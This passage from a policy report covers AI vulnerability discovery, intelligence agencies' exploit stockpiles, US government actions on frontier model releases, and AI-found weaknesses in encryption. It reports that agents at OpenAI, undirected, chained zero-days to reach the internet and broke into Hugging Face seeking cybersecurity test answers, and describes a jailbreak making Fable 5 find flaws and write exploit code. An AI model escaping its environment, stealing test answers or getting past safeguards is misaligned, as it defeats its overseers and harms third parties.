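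Investigators can also get a court order for data that a company stores in readable form, trick a suspect into giving up a password, or recruit someone in the conversation. None of these fully replaces a phone exploit, but together they make police less likely to lose all access at once.

A government could still order a backdoor, as in Green's fourth step, even if AI would find it as easily as any other flaw. The software's maker would know about the backdoor from the start and could set its own scanning tools to ignore it. The much greater concern is that a foreign intelligence service could use AI to find the backdoor, which strengthens Green's warning. He thinks governments might once have hidden a backdoor in exported software to spy on other countries, but that this will probably work less well now. A foreign service could also steal the credentials that police use to open the backdoor,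 without having to search for it.

Some people would welcome agencies going dark because they object to all government hacking. Green worries that backdoors would replace the hacking, weakening American systems and giving foreign adversaries new ways in. A backdoor could also put more people at risk than an exploit does, because it is in every copy of the product and the maker is not allowed to fix it. Agencies use an exploit only against chosen targets and may lose it when the maker issues a patch.

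The FBI led the American campaign for backdoors in 2014, and a shortage of exploits would hurt police more than the NSA. Pressure for backdoors could therefore return even if the largest spy agencies were doing well. The NSA might have mixed feelings about a new campaign, because it also has to protect the systems that a backdoor would weaken.

### Why the largest agencies may gain

An agency's position depends on how fast it finds flaws as well as how fast it loses them. Suppose it finds F new flaws a year and loses a share r of its stockpile each year. The stockpile stops growing or shrinking when finds equal losses, which happens at F/r flaws. With invented numbers, the possibilities look like this:

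| Situation | New flaws a year (F) | Share lost a year (r) | Stockpile settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Only the makers use AI | 10 | 30% | 33 |
| The agency uses AI equally well | 30 | 30% | 100 |
| Useful flaws become scarce, as Green expects | 2 | 30% | 7 |

In the third case, the agency has as many flaws as before, but each one lasts about three years on average instead of ten. The agency has to turn them into exploits much faster, and AI helps with that as well. Building the Linux exploit, which took Mythos Preview less than a day, was easier than attacking a modern phone. But an agency that could work anywhere near that fast would have less need for a large stockpile, because it could wait until it had a target to look for a flaw.

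Agencies are well placed to use a cyber-capable model because they already have most of the other things a break-in requires. They employ people who can judge whether an exploit will work, and they have malware ready to install and servers to control it. They may also know from earlier spying exactly which version of a firewall a foreign ministry runs. An ordinary criminal with the same model may have none of this.

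An agency can also concentrate its effort. Microsoft has to search all its products, fix what it finds and persuade customers to install the patches. An agency that wants to read one ministry's email needs only one way in, and it can spend its whole budget on the few products the ministry uses.

American agencies may have the best chance of finding flaws in foreign products. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese firms from using Mythos, so an American agency with access could search a Chinese-made router with a model that the manufacturer cannot use. This advantage shrinks as Chinese models improve, and Green thinks they have already shown that no single lab will keep the ability to find flaws to itself.

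In another post on the same blog, Green describes what AI agents at OpenAI did without anyone directing them to. Around April 2026, agents in the company's training and testing systems began looking for a way onto the internet. By late May they had found one, through a chain of zero-days in the server that supplied their software packages. They later used two more zero-days in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they had concluded that the answers to a cybersecurity test might be stored there.

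An agency could use the same abilities against a foreign network, but it would have to make the agents much quieter. One of OpenAI's teams saw an agent posting on a shared message board in late May but did nothing. In early July, the agents sent so much traffic that the package server crashed. A foreign ministry with alert defenders might have noticed much sooner, and the agency could then have lost the use of every flaw the agents had exploited.

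Governments are also becoming targets of such attacks. Taiwan's digital ministry reported an "abnormal attack" that began on 20 July 2026, according to This Week in Security, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. Researchers at the security firm Dream said AI agents had worked together like a team of hackers to steal government data with little human help. Dream did not name the targeted country, but the Financial Times and Reuters identified it as Taiwan. According to the newsletter, the signs pointed to China as the attacker.

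If a state was responsible, the attack shows a spy agency gaining from AI while another government loses. The NSA could gain or lose in the same way, because its hackers may find more flaws than ever while its defenders face more spy agencies that can do the same. Smaller countries may gain the most relative to their starting point, because a model can do some of the work of specialists they could never hire.

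### What is known about the NSA and Mythos

The first accounts of the agencies' reaction were vague. Defense One published *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* in the week of the April launch. An anonymous person familiar with several intelligence agencies' thinking said the agencies wanted secure code and wanted to use AI to find network vulnerabilities. Another said NSA analysts had been chatting casually about the model. Neither said the NSA was using it.

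A company official told the same outlet that Anthropic had briefed senior people across the government. The official named the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian AI testing centre within the standards body NIST. Neither is a spy agency, but the official did not present the list as complete.

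Later press reports date the NSA's access to April 2026 and describe use of the model against foreign targets. The CEPA commentary by Elly Rostoum also cites reports that the agency uses Mythos but does not independently confirm them. Use against foreign targets could mean, for example, that an analyst has the model translate and sort stolen documents, or that an operator has it find a flaw and write the exploit. Only the second use would replace flaws the agency had lost.

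Mythos reportedly succeeded within hours in a test on classified systems. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so testers would usually have to connect the model to the network or to a copy of it. The reported time would then measure how quickly the model got through the defences from there. That would alarm the people who run the network, because a spy or a dishonest employee might start from the same place. But it would not show that a foreign service could reach the network from outside or remove secrets unnoticed. It also would not show that the model had used any zero-days, since old software and weak passwords can be enough.

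Such a test is also defensive work if the government runs it on its own systems, because it would reveal weaknesses for the government to fix. It would provide little evidence about whether the NSA was adding to its stockpile.

The terms of access matter because a contract could allow one kind of work and forbid the other. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic quarreled publicly with the Pentagon and was blacklisted as a result. According to Defense One, the quarrel was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its tools for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Neither restriction would by itself stop an American agency from using the tools to hack a foreign ministry.

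Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command who now works for the consultancy PwC, saw "huge potential" in the model for the government's hackers. She also told the outlet to expect "a real equity conversation". If the government exploits a flaw in an adversary's network, she said, it will have to defend American infrastructure against the same flaw. Adamski was predicting an argument inside government about whether to keep the flaws AI finds secret or report them. She did not predict a fight with AI companies or accuse any agency of wanting to hold back a model.

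The argument she expects could happen far more often. The review board normally meets once a month, while a model can produce dozens of findings in one search. The argument will also sometimes come too late. If an NSA analyst and a Microsoft engineer find the same SharePoint flaw with Mythos, Microsoft can patch it while the agencies are still deciding what to do.

Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, told Defense One he hoped companies would patch flaws faster as AI found more of them. If they did, American agencies would lose some of their access too.

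### How four release policies would affect an agency

A developer's decision about who gets a model affects how long the flaws an agency already holds will last, how easily the agency finds new ones, and what rival attackers can do. The table below analyzes four release policies based on each group's incentives and abilities. Nobody has measured the policies side by side.

| Release policy (analysis) | Effect on held flaws | Effect on the agency's new finds | Effect on rival attackers |
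|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | They lose value fast in well-maintained software, because anyone can search for them | The agency can run the model in secret, but others soon find many of the same flaws | They gain the most, and nobody can withdraw the model |
| Public release with safeguards | Developers find and fix some of them, as far as the safeguards allow | The public version helps little, so the agency needs a special arrangement | They gain something, especially if they get past the safeguards |
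| Access for defenders only | They disappear quickly from the defenders' own products and more slowly elsewhere | The agency gains nothing directly unless it also gets access | They must wait for a similar model, steal access or study published patches |
| Access for government only | They last longest, because makers cannot search with the model | The agency gains the most, and its finds last longer | They cannot use the model, but the software they attack stays unrepaired |

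An agency that cared only about breaking into computers would prefer government-only access. Its choice among the other three would depend on its targets. If the most valuable flaws it knew of were in iPhones, Windows and Chrome, giving the model to Apple, Microsoft and Google would be one of the worst outcomes, even if nobody else received it. If the flaws were in obscure industrial equipment whose makers were not given the model, the agency would lose far less from that policy than from open weights.

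An agency that was also responsible for defence might choose differently. Government-only access would leave hospitals and weapons makers with unpatched software, putting them in danger as soon as a foreign intelligence service had a similar model. The NSA is responsible for both intelligence gathering and defence, so nobody can infer its preference from the table alone.

Real policies also mix these types. Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to defenders, and if the reports about the NSA are right, at least one spy agency had it from the same month. That agency would lose flaws it already held when Glasswing partners found them, and gain new ones from its own searches. Its access would help it replace the flaws it lost, but would not stop Apple's or Microsoft's engineers from finding those still in its stockpile.

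Project Glasswing is therefore poor evidence that anyone withheld Mythos Preview to protect a stockpile of secret flaws. That motive and fear of criminal misuse explain keeping the model from the public equally well, but fear of criminal misuse is a much better explanation for giving it to the makers of the most widely attacked software.

In a weaker version of the stockpile explanation, an agency might have accepted Glasswing as a compromise, since a fully public release would have exposed flaws in many more products. But a developer worried only about misuse would also have limited the release, so that choice does not show which motive was behind it.

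Government-only access would be better evidence, because it would deny the model to the companies best able to repair the flaws. Even then, officials might sincerely fear that a company would leak the model or let a foreign spy use it. An exclusion that matched an agency's needs would be more telling. For example, if a firewall maker met all of Anthropic's security requirements and officials still blocked its application while the NSA was using a flaw in its product, fear of misuse would not easily explain the decision.

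## How does the US government influence which models are released?

No American law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. But in June 2026 the US government caused Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public release of one of its own for almost as long. The government can influence a release in four ways: buying or refusing to buy, export controls, voluntary testing before release, and private requests. Fear of misuse, especially by foreigners, is the best-supported motive for the June interventions. No public evidence shows that officials acted to protect software flaws that intelligence agencies keep secret, although the new testing system gives the NSA an opportunity and a reason to do so.

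### The government as a customer

In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger the systems that depend on them. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the designation came after Anthropic refused to relax some of its limits on military use. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the Pentagon's action.

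This power comes from the government's control over its own contracts. A developer can lose a lot of business as a result, but it can still sell to anyone else. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 in June with the dispute still unresolved. Even within the Defense Department, the designation did not block all use of Anthropic's models. The NSA, which is part of the department, obtained exceptions that let it use Mythos.

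A designation may still influence other companies. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to its rival. This is his inference, but a reasonable one.

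Procurement can also speed up the release of models. An anonymous official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon had begun using a Google Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. On 5 June, the White House issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI and national security (Paul, Weiss). Defense One describes a June directive that tells defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay, and to buy from several suppliers. Those instructions give agencies a reason to want developers to finish powerful models and sell them, at least to the agencies themselves.

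### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created the voluntary testing programme. A developer finishing a model that may be very good at hacking can ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of hacking ability, after consulting several White House and cybersecurity officials. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose.

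The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, and the order sets no period between that release and the public one. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

One clause prevents the order from being read as authority for any mandatory licence or approval. Mandatory licensing would need a statute, and the order does not invoke one, according to an essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal.

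The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry, in consultation with the NSA and others, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. An agency that helps run such a body might learn of many flaws before software vendors fix them. The order does not forbid the NSA to use what it learns there, or mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

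Officials had 60 days to design the testing programme, so neither the test nor the threshold had to exist before August. The government made its first major intervention ten days after the signing, under a different law.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the two models came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying the company now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

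The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. It does not explain how, but the general shutdown is the most likely cause.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

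Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model in the test, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but dozens of cybersecurity experts also objected to the ban and signed a letter asking the government to lift it, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*.

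Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of attempts, but it also refused more harmless coding requests. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) cites a Semafor report that these partners included large American firms and government agencies. Four days later, a second letter ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Cybersecurity News, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

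The controls' longer-lasting effect may be on later models. As the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access, before broad release, to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff to work with government testers, computing power for the testers' research, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and participation in the new clearinghouse. Some of this continued earlier cooperation.

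### Was the order lawful?

Export controls usually apply to goods such as chips bound for China. The Commerce Department can privately notify an exporter that a particular kind of sale needs a licence, through what is known as an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as fairly routine for chips but the breadth of the letter to Anthropic as unprecedented. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

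Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick had based it on a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that neither fits the letter well. The regulation covers only those countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country, and Lutnick did not identify the military-intelligence use he feared.

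A deeper problem is whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. If a company in California gives controlled source code to a foreign engineer, the law treats that as an export to the engineer's home country, because the company has released the technology. A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

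Commerce could reply that access to a model is nearly as good as release, because a rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing it. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules on foreigners inside the United States exempt that version. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

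The weakness of the legal case made little difference at first, because a company with ninety minutes to comply will probably obey and argue afterwards. The technical limit is firmer, since a licence requirement cannot retrieve an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone. It first showed government officials its plans and what the models could do, and the officials asked for a slower start. On 26 June, OpenAI released only a preview to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" when he announced it.

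Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were participating. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that the White House approved the partners. It also reports, citing Politico, that OpenAI consulted the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director, neither of which is an intelligence agency.

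OpenAI complied but said it did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE, 2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The models became public the next day (Coleman, 2026), weeks before the voluntary framework was final.

The government needs no legal basis for a private request because the company is free to refuse. OpenAI was less free to refuse than usual because its request came two weeks after the order to Anthropic. Requests also leave little record. The public knows about this one because OpenAI announced it, but another developer might agree to delay a model without telling anyone.

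### Voluntary testing or licensing?

Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though none would alone. The government now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He writes that the order to Anthropic is an implicit threat behind every later request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from the political right.

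The government finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. AI Now Institute says only participating companies know the details, and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether a participating company could share a model with a foreign government. As a compromise, Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the hacking tests classified but making the threshold for review public, so that developers know whether their model will face review.

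The term "de facto licensing" describes what happened to GPT-5.6 fairly well, because OpenAI waited for approval before launching. It is less clear that the term fits the whole system, because both publicly known interventions ended within three weeks and the order gives no one the power to refuse a release. A real licence would also come with published criteria and a way to appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the result an "almost vibes-based system" in a Politico interview quoted by PYMNTS.

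The framework also has large gaps. Officials told companies that it would not cover open-weight models. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, worries about models that a company has trained but only its own staff can use. Those may be the company's strongest models, and a review that begins when a developer plans a release could miss them for months.

### A spy agency or a civilian tester

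Two very different bodies examine models for the government. One is CAISI, the civilian testing centre at NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. It doesn't serve an intelligence agency, and it has published some of its results, including evaluations of Chinese DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026. During the Fable dispute, it tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

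The June order gives the director of the NSA the central decision of which models are covered. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role in designing the process, and the director does not have to consult NIST about a particular model.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that CAISI had also been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the report. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working and, where possible, publishing. He argued that published results help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

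The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One. He did not name any companies or say whether the NSA already had an unreleased model. Access could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers, or testing a model against classified networks. Kosiba's remark does not show that the agency wants to keep models from others.

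The NSA is worth involving because its staff know what a real attack requires and can compare a model with classified methods that a civilian tester may never see. The agency also does defensive work on AI. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes a unit meant to promote the secure use of advanced AI in national security systems and among defence suppliers.

The NSA, however, has its own interest in the results. Suppose that during the 30 days an NSA tester points a new model at the imaginary firewall, and the model finds the faulty login page. If the flaw is new to the agency, the agency gains a way into the foreign ministry before the firewall's maker has received the model. If the agency was already using the flaw, it learns that the model could expose the flaw. It could then hurry to collect the ministry's files, look for another way in, or argue for delaying the release or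 keeping the firewall maker off the list of trusted partners. CAISI would have no comparable stake, provided nobody had told it about the flaw the NSA was holding.

A contract could prevent some of this. The order allows for "use" and "nondisclosure" requirements when a developer hands over a model, so a company could insist that the NSA only test the model and report any software flaws to the software's makers. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether any company has done so. They also cannot see the classified test, the threshold or the list of covered models.

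### The claim of a hidden review

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, describes government involvement that goes well beyond the public framework. It reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". It compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

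The sourcing for this claim is thin. VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, writes that he picked up his information during a week in Washington and San Francisco, but he doesn't attribute the claim to officials, company staff or documents, even anonymously. He also doesn't name a rejected model, a developer or a date. He may have excellent sources, since people at the top of government and the AI companies talk to him, but readers can't judge them.

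His wording also allows a more modest reading. He says the NSA slowed models and "the administration" rejected them. The administration caused a company to pull back Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it delayed GPT-5.6. If his "several" includes those models, there could be few unknown cases. A rejection before release would be new, and would probably have required the developer's consent, given what the June order says about mandatory approval.

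Two days later, Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed reports that it had asked AI companies to pause research on encryption. This allegation is separate from the one about rejected models, so the NSA's response does little to settle whether a hidden review exists. However, the government already has an undisclosed framework, and the NSA's director decides which models fall under it, which supports VandeHei's broader account.

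### What were officials trying to achieve?

The dispute over military use almost fully explains the supply-chain designation. The Pentagon made the designation after Anthropic refused its terms, and its official concern was depending on an unreliable supplier. The designation did not stop Apple or Microsoft from using Mythos to find flaws, so it would not have protected an agency's stockpile of secret flaws.

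The 12 June order is harder to explain. A faulty safeguard seems to have prompted it, because the order followed the Amazon report and ended once Anthropic had blocked the technique. But Lutnick did not mention a jailbreak in his letter, and he included Mythos 5. Officials learned nothing new about Mythos 5 from a way around Fable's protections, because Mythos 5 barely had them. They may have wanted to stop all use of the underlying model until they understood the problem.

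Fear of foreign rivals explains other features of the order. Lutnick chose a regulation about foreign military intelligence and restricted only foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom might have been able to steal the model. But the order covered citizens of close allies too, and none of the publicly described fixes had much to do with theft. The government may have chosen export controls mainly because they were the fastest tool available.

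Some observers suspected that the White House acted out of a grudge against Anthropic. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the administration on AI, wondered whether the White House was using the law as a weapon against the company. It also cites a remark in Axios that Anthropic had not done "a great job" of talking to the administration. Consistent with a grudge, officials did not act against other models that could reproduce the Amazon result. But two weeks later they asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, without any similar feud. The quarrel might therefore explain why Anthropic got a sudden order and OpenAI a polite request, but it does not explain well why officials intervened at all.

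Of the possible motives for the order, protecting intelligence methods has the least support. The withdrawal did deprive software makers of a powerful tool for finding bugs for a while, which would help an agency that keeps flaws secret. But the order left American companies legally free to use Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut them off. When officials relaxed the controls, they first allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5, the version best suited to finding flaws. An agency trying to protect its stockpile of flaws would have wanted that model restored last. It would also have been unlikely to choose a measure that cut off access for parts of the NSA.

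The government gave no detailed public reason for the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6. Concern about hacking is the most plausible one, since OpenAI and others were by then producing models with abilities similar to those of Mythos. Restricting the preview to vetted partners also fits a fear of foreign use. The delay would have protected few of the flaws that agencies hold. Even an agency losing 60 percent of its stockpile a year, the invented high rate used earlier, would lose only about three flaws in every 100 over 13 days. The delay could have given an agency time to test the model and prepare replacements, but nobody has reported that this happened.

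VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause their research on breaking encryption because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. He gives no motive for the model rejections he describes, and writes that it is "not entirely clear" why the government keeps this regulation hidden. Without knowing what the rejected models could do or who objected to them, outsiders cannot tell a sensible safety decision from an attempt to protect a secret flaw.

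## What happened when AI models found weaknesses in encryption?

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased AI models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government, and on 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to newer methods without saying which old ones were weak. According to anonymous sources, the NSA had already persuaded the leading AI companies to pause this research and was considering lasting controls on it. If the sources are right, the NSA has held back AI research, but there is no public evidence that it did so to protect a secret of its own.

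### What public-key encryption protects

Suppose an ambassador's laptop has to send a report to the foreign ministry over a network that spies can tap. The two computers need a shared secret key, but a spy would see any key they sent openly. Public-key encryption solves this problem with a calculation that is easy to do and extremely hard to reverse.

In the elliptic-curve version, both computers start from the same public point, G, on a mathematical curve. The laptop picks a secret number a, adds G to itself a times by a special rule, and sends the result, aG. The ministry's computer picks a secret number b and sends bG. Each computer then multiplies the point it received by its own secret number, so both get abG, which they can use as the key. A spy who recorded the exchange has G, aG and bG, but needs a or b to work out the key. On a 256-bit curve, the laptop can calculate aG in a few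 hundred steps by repeated doubling. Working back from aG to a takes about 2^128 steps by the best published method, which would take a computer doing a trillion steps a second roughly ten billion billion years.

Public-key methods also produce digital signatures. The maker of the imaginary firewall signs each update with a secret key, and the firewall uses the matching public key to check that the update is genuine. Anyone who could forge the signature could make the firewall install spyware.

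Public-key encryption depends on hard mathematical problems, and Matthew Green, the cryptographer who expects useful software flaws to run out, wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that people had found only a handful of suitable ones. They include the elliptic-curve problem, the problem behind the older RSA method, and problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Green thinks too few people have studied these problems for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists. He is less worried about ciphers such as AES, which scramble the messages once both sides have a key, because their designers deliberately made them messy and hard to untangle.

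If someone found a faster way to get from aG to a, no patch could repair the curve, so both ends of each connection would have to switch to another method. Some devices could not switch, because the chip that checks their software may have its signature method fixed at the factory. NSA (2026) warned that such equipment could need costly replacement. Sending out a fix is also risky once an attacker can forge the signature on it.

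A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves, so NIST has already approved post-quantum replacements designed to withstand one. The main two, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on lattices.

### How Claude weakened HAWK

The clearest public example of AI finding a weakness in such methods came on 28 July 2026. It involved HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a further post-quantum standard and that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher running the experiment was not an expert in lattice cryptography and gave the model mostly practical advice, such as how to keep track of its ideas.

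A HAWK user starts with a simple lattice and publishes a disguised description of it. Anyone who can undo the disguise can forge that user's signature. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could undo it faster by finding a particular kind of symmetry in the lattice, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could feasibly be found. Of two copies of the model that investigated, one rejected the idea too early and the other found the symmetry. After exchanging messages, they agreed that the attack worked.

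For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of operations needed to recover the secret key fell from about 2^64 (roughly 18 billion billion) to about 2^38 (roughly 275 billion), a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. At a billion operations a second, the attack would have taken 585 years before the discovery and less than five minutes after it. The actual attack ran for a few hours, probably because each "operation" in such an estimate involves many processor steps.

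No one was relying on HAWK, and its designers had offered the smallest version only as a challenge for attackers. Larger versions remain impractical to break. But the attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key size, and doubling the keys to compensate would remove much of the efficiency that made it attractive. Green thought HAWK was now very unlikely to become a standard. He was more concerned that the attack had needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had, and other methods may have weaknesses that experts missed in the same way.

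The model also made an attack 200 to 800 times faster against a reduced version of AES, which has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. An attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, so the result has no practical use. Two researchers spent nearly a month checking the attack. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the key.

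Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies, and then published everything. This process was close to coordinated disclosure for a software flaw, and it was safe because no product used HAWK. The researchers ended by asking what they should do if a model found a weakness with immediate effects in the real world, a situation that arose later that year.

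### From private talks to a public warning

Most of what is known about the following months comes from journalists. VandeHei writes that the Trump administration and the AI companies had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. He says Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, he writes, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He gives no source for this, though part of it fits Anthropic's account of discussing its July results with officials.

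*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News on 6 December, cites two anonymous people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The pauses seem to have begun in the autumn. Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, according to one of them, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The Information had reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November.

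That same day, Anthropic published new research on lattices. It may have finished the work before October, or its pause may have been narrower than Reuters' sources suggested. The papers caused some confusion because many readers connected them with the secret findings. Soghoian, an independent security expert, explains that outside cryptographers judged the papers interesting but no threat to encryption in use.

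The first official statement came on 2 December, when the NSA told the owners of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods immediately and confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. In a second statement, quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Google, Amazon, Apple and other large companies backed the call for an upgrade, according to *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026). VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the AI companies had expected.

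NIST (2026) followed on 3 December, expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards and promising a faster timetable for retiring the older ones. It did not name any weak method. Soghoian noted that NIST's reassurance seemed to be about Anthropic's published lattice papers and did not explain the private discoveries.

Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the central facts in a joint statement, writing that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", but they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or immediately threaten the public. Both companies had brought forward their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

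They had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Without those dates, outsiders cannot tell how long officials knew before warning the public. If a discovery prompted Anthropic's pause in October, the delay was at least a month.

### Which methods are weak?

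Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected methods, so everything in the following table is unconfirmed. Much of the guessing started from the NSA's technical guidance of 2 December, which told operators to look for methods missing from its approved lists. The only elliptic curves on those lists are two large ones, P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from this that the smaller 256-bit curves were the problem. Web browsers, messaging apps and many other products use those curves.

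| Who | Unconfirmed suggestion | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library | 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought | The methods the NSA told operators to look for |
| Bruce Schneier | P-256, a common 256-bit curve, is broken | An unnamed source he considers reliable |
| Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare | People should assume that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected | A briefing given to Cloudflare |

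The NSA's list is weak evidence by itself. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the agency typically recommends only one method from each family, so an omitted method is not necessarily insecure. Shostack (2026) recounts in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince later softened his warning and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, the former White House and NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. But the separate guesses overlap on elliptic curves, which The New York Times also identified as an area of concern on 7 December.

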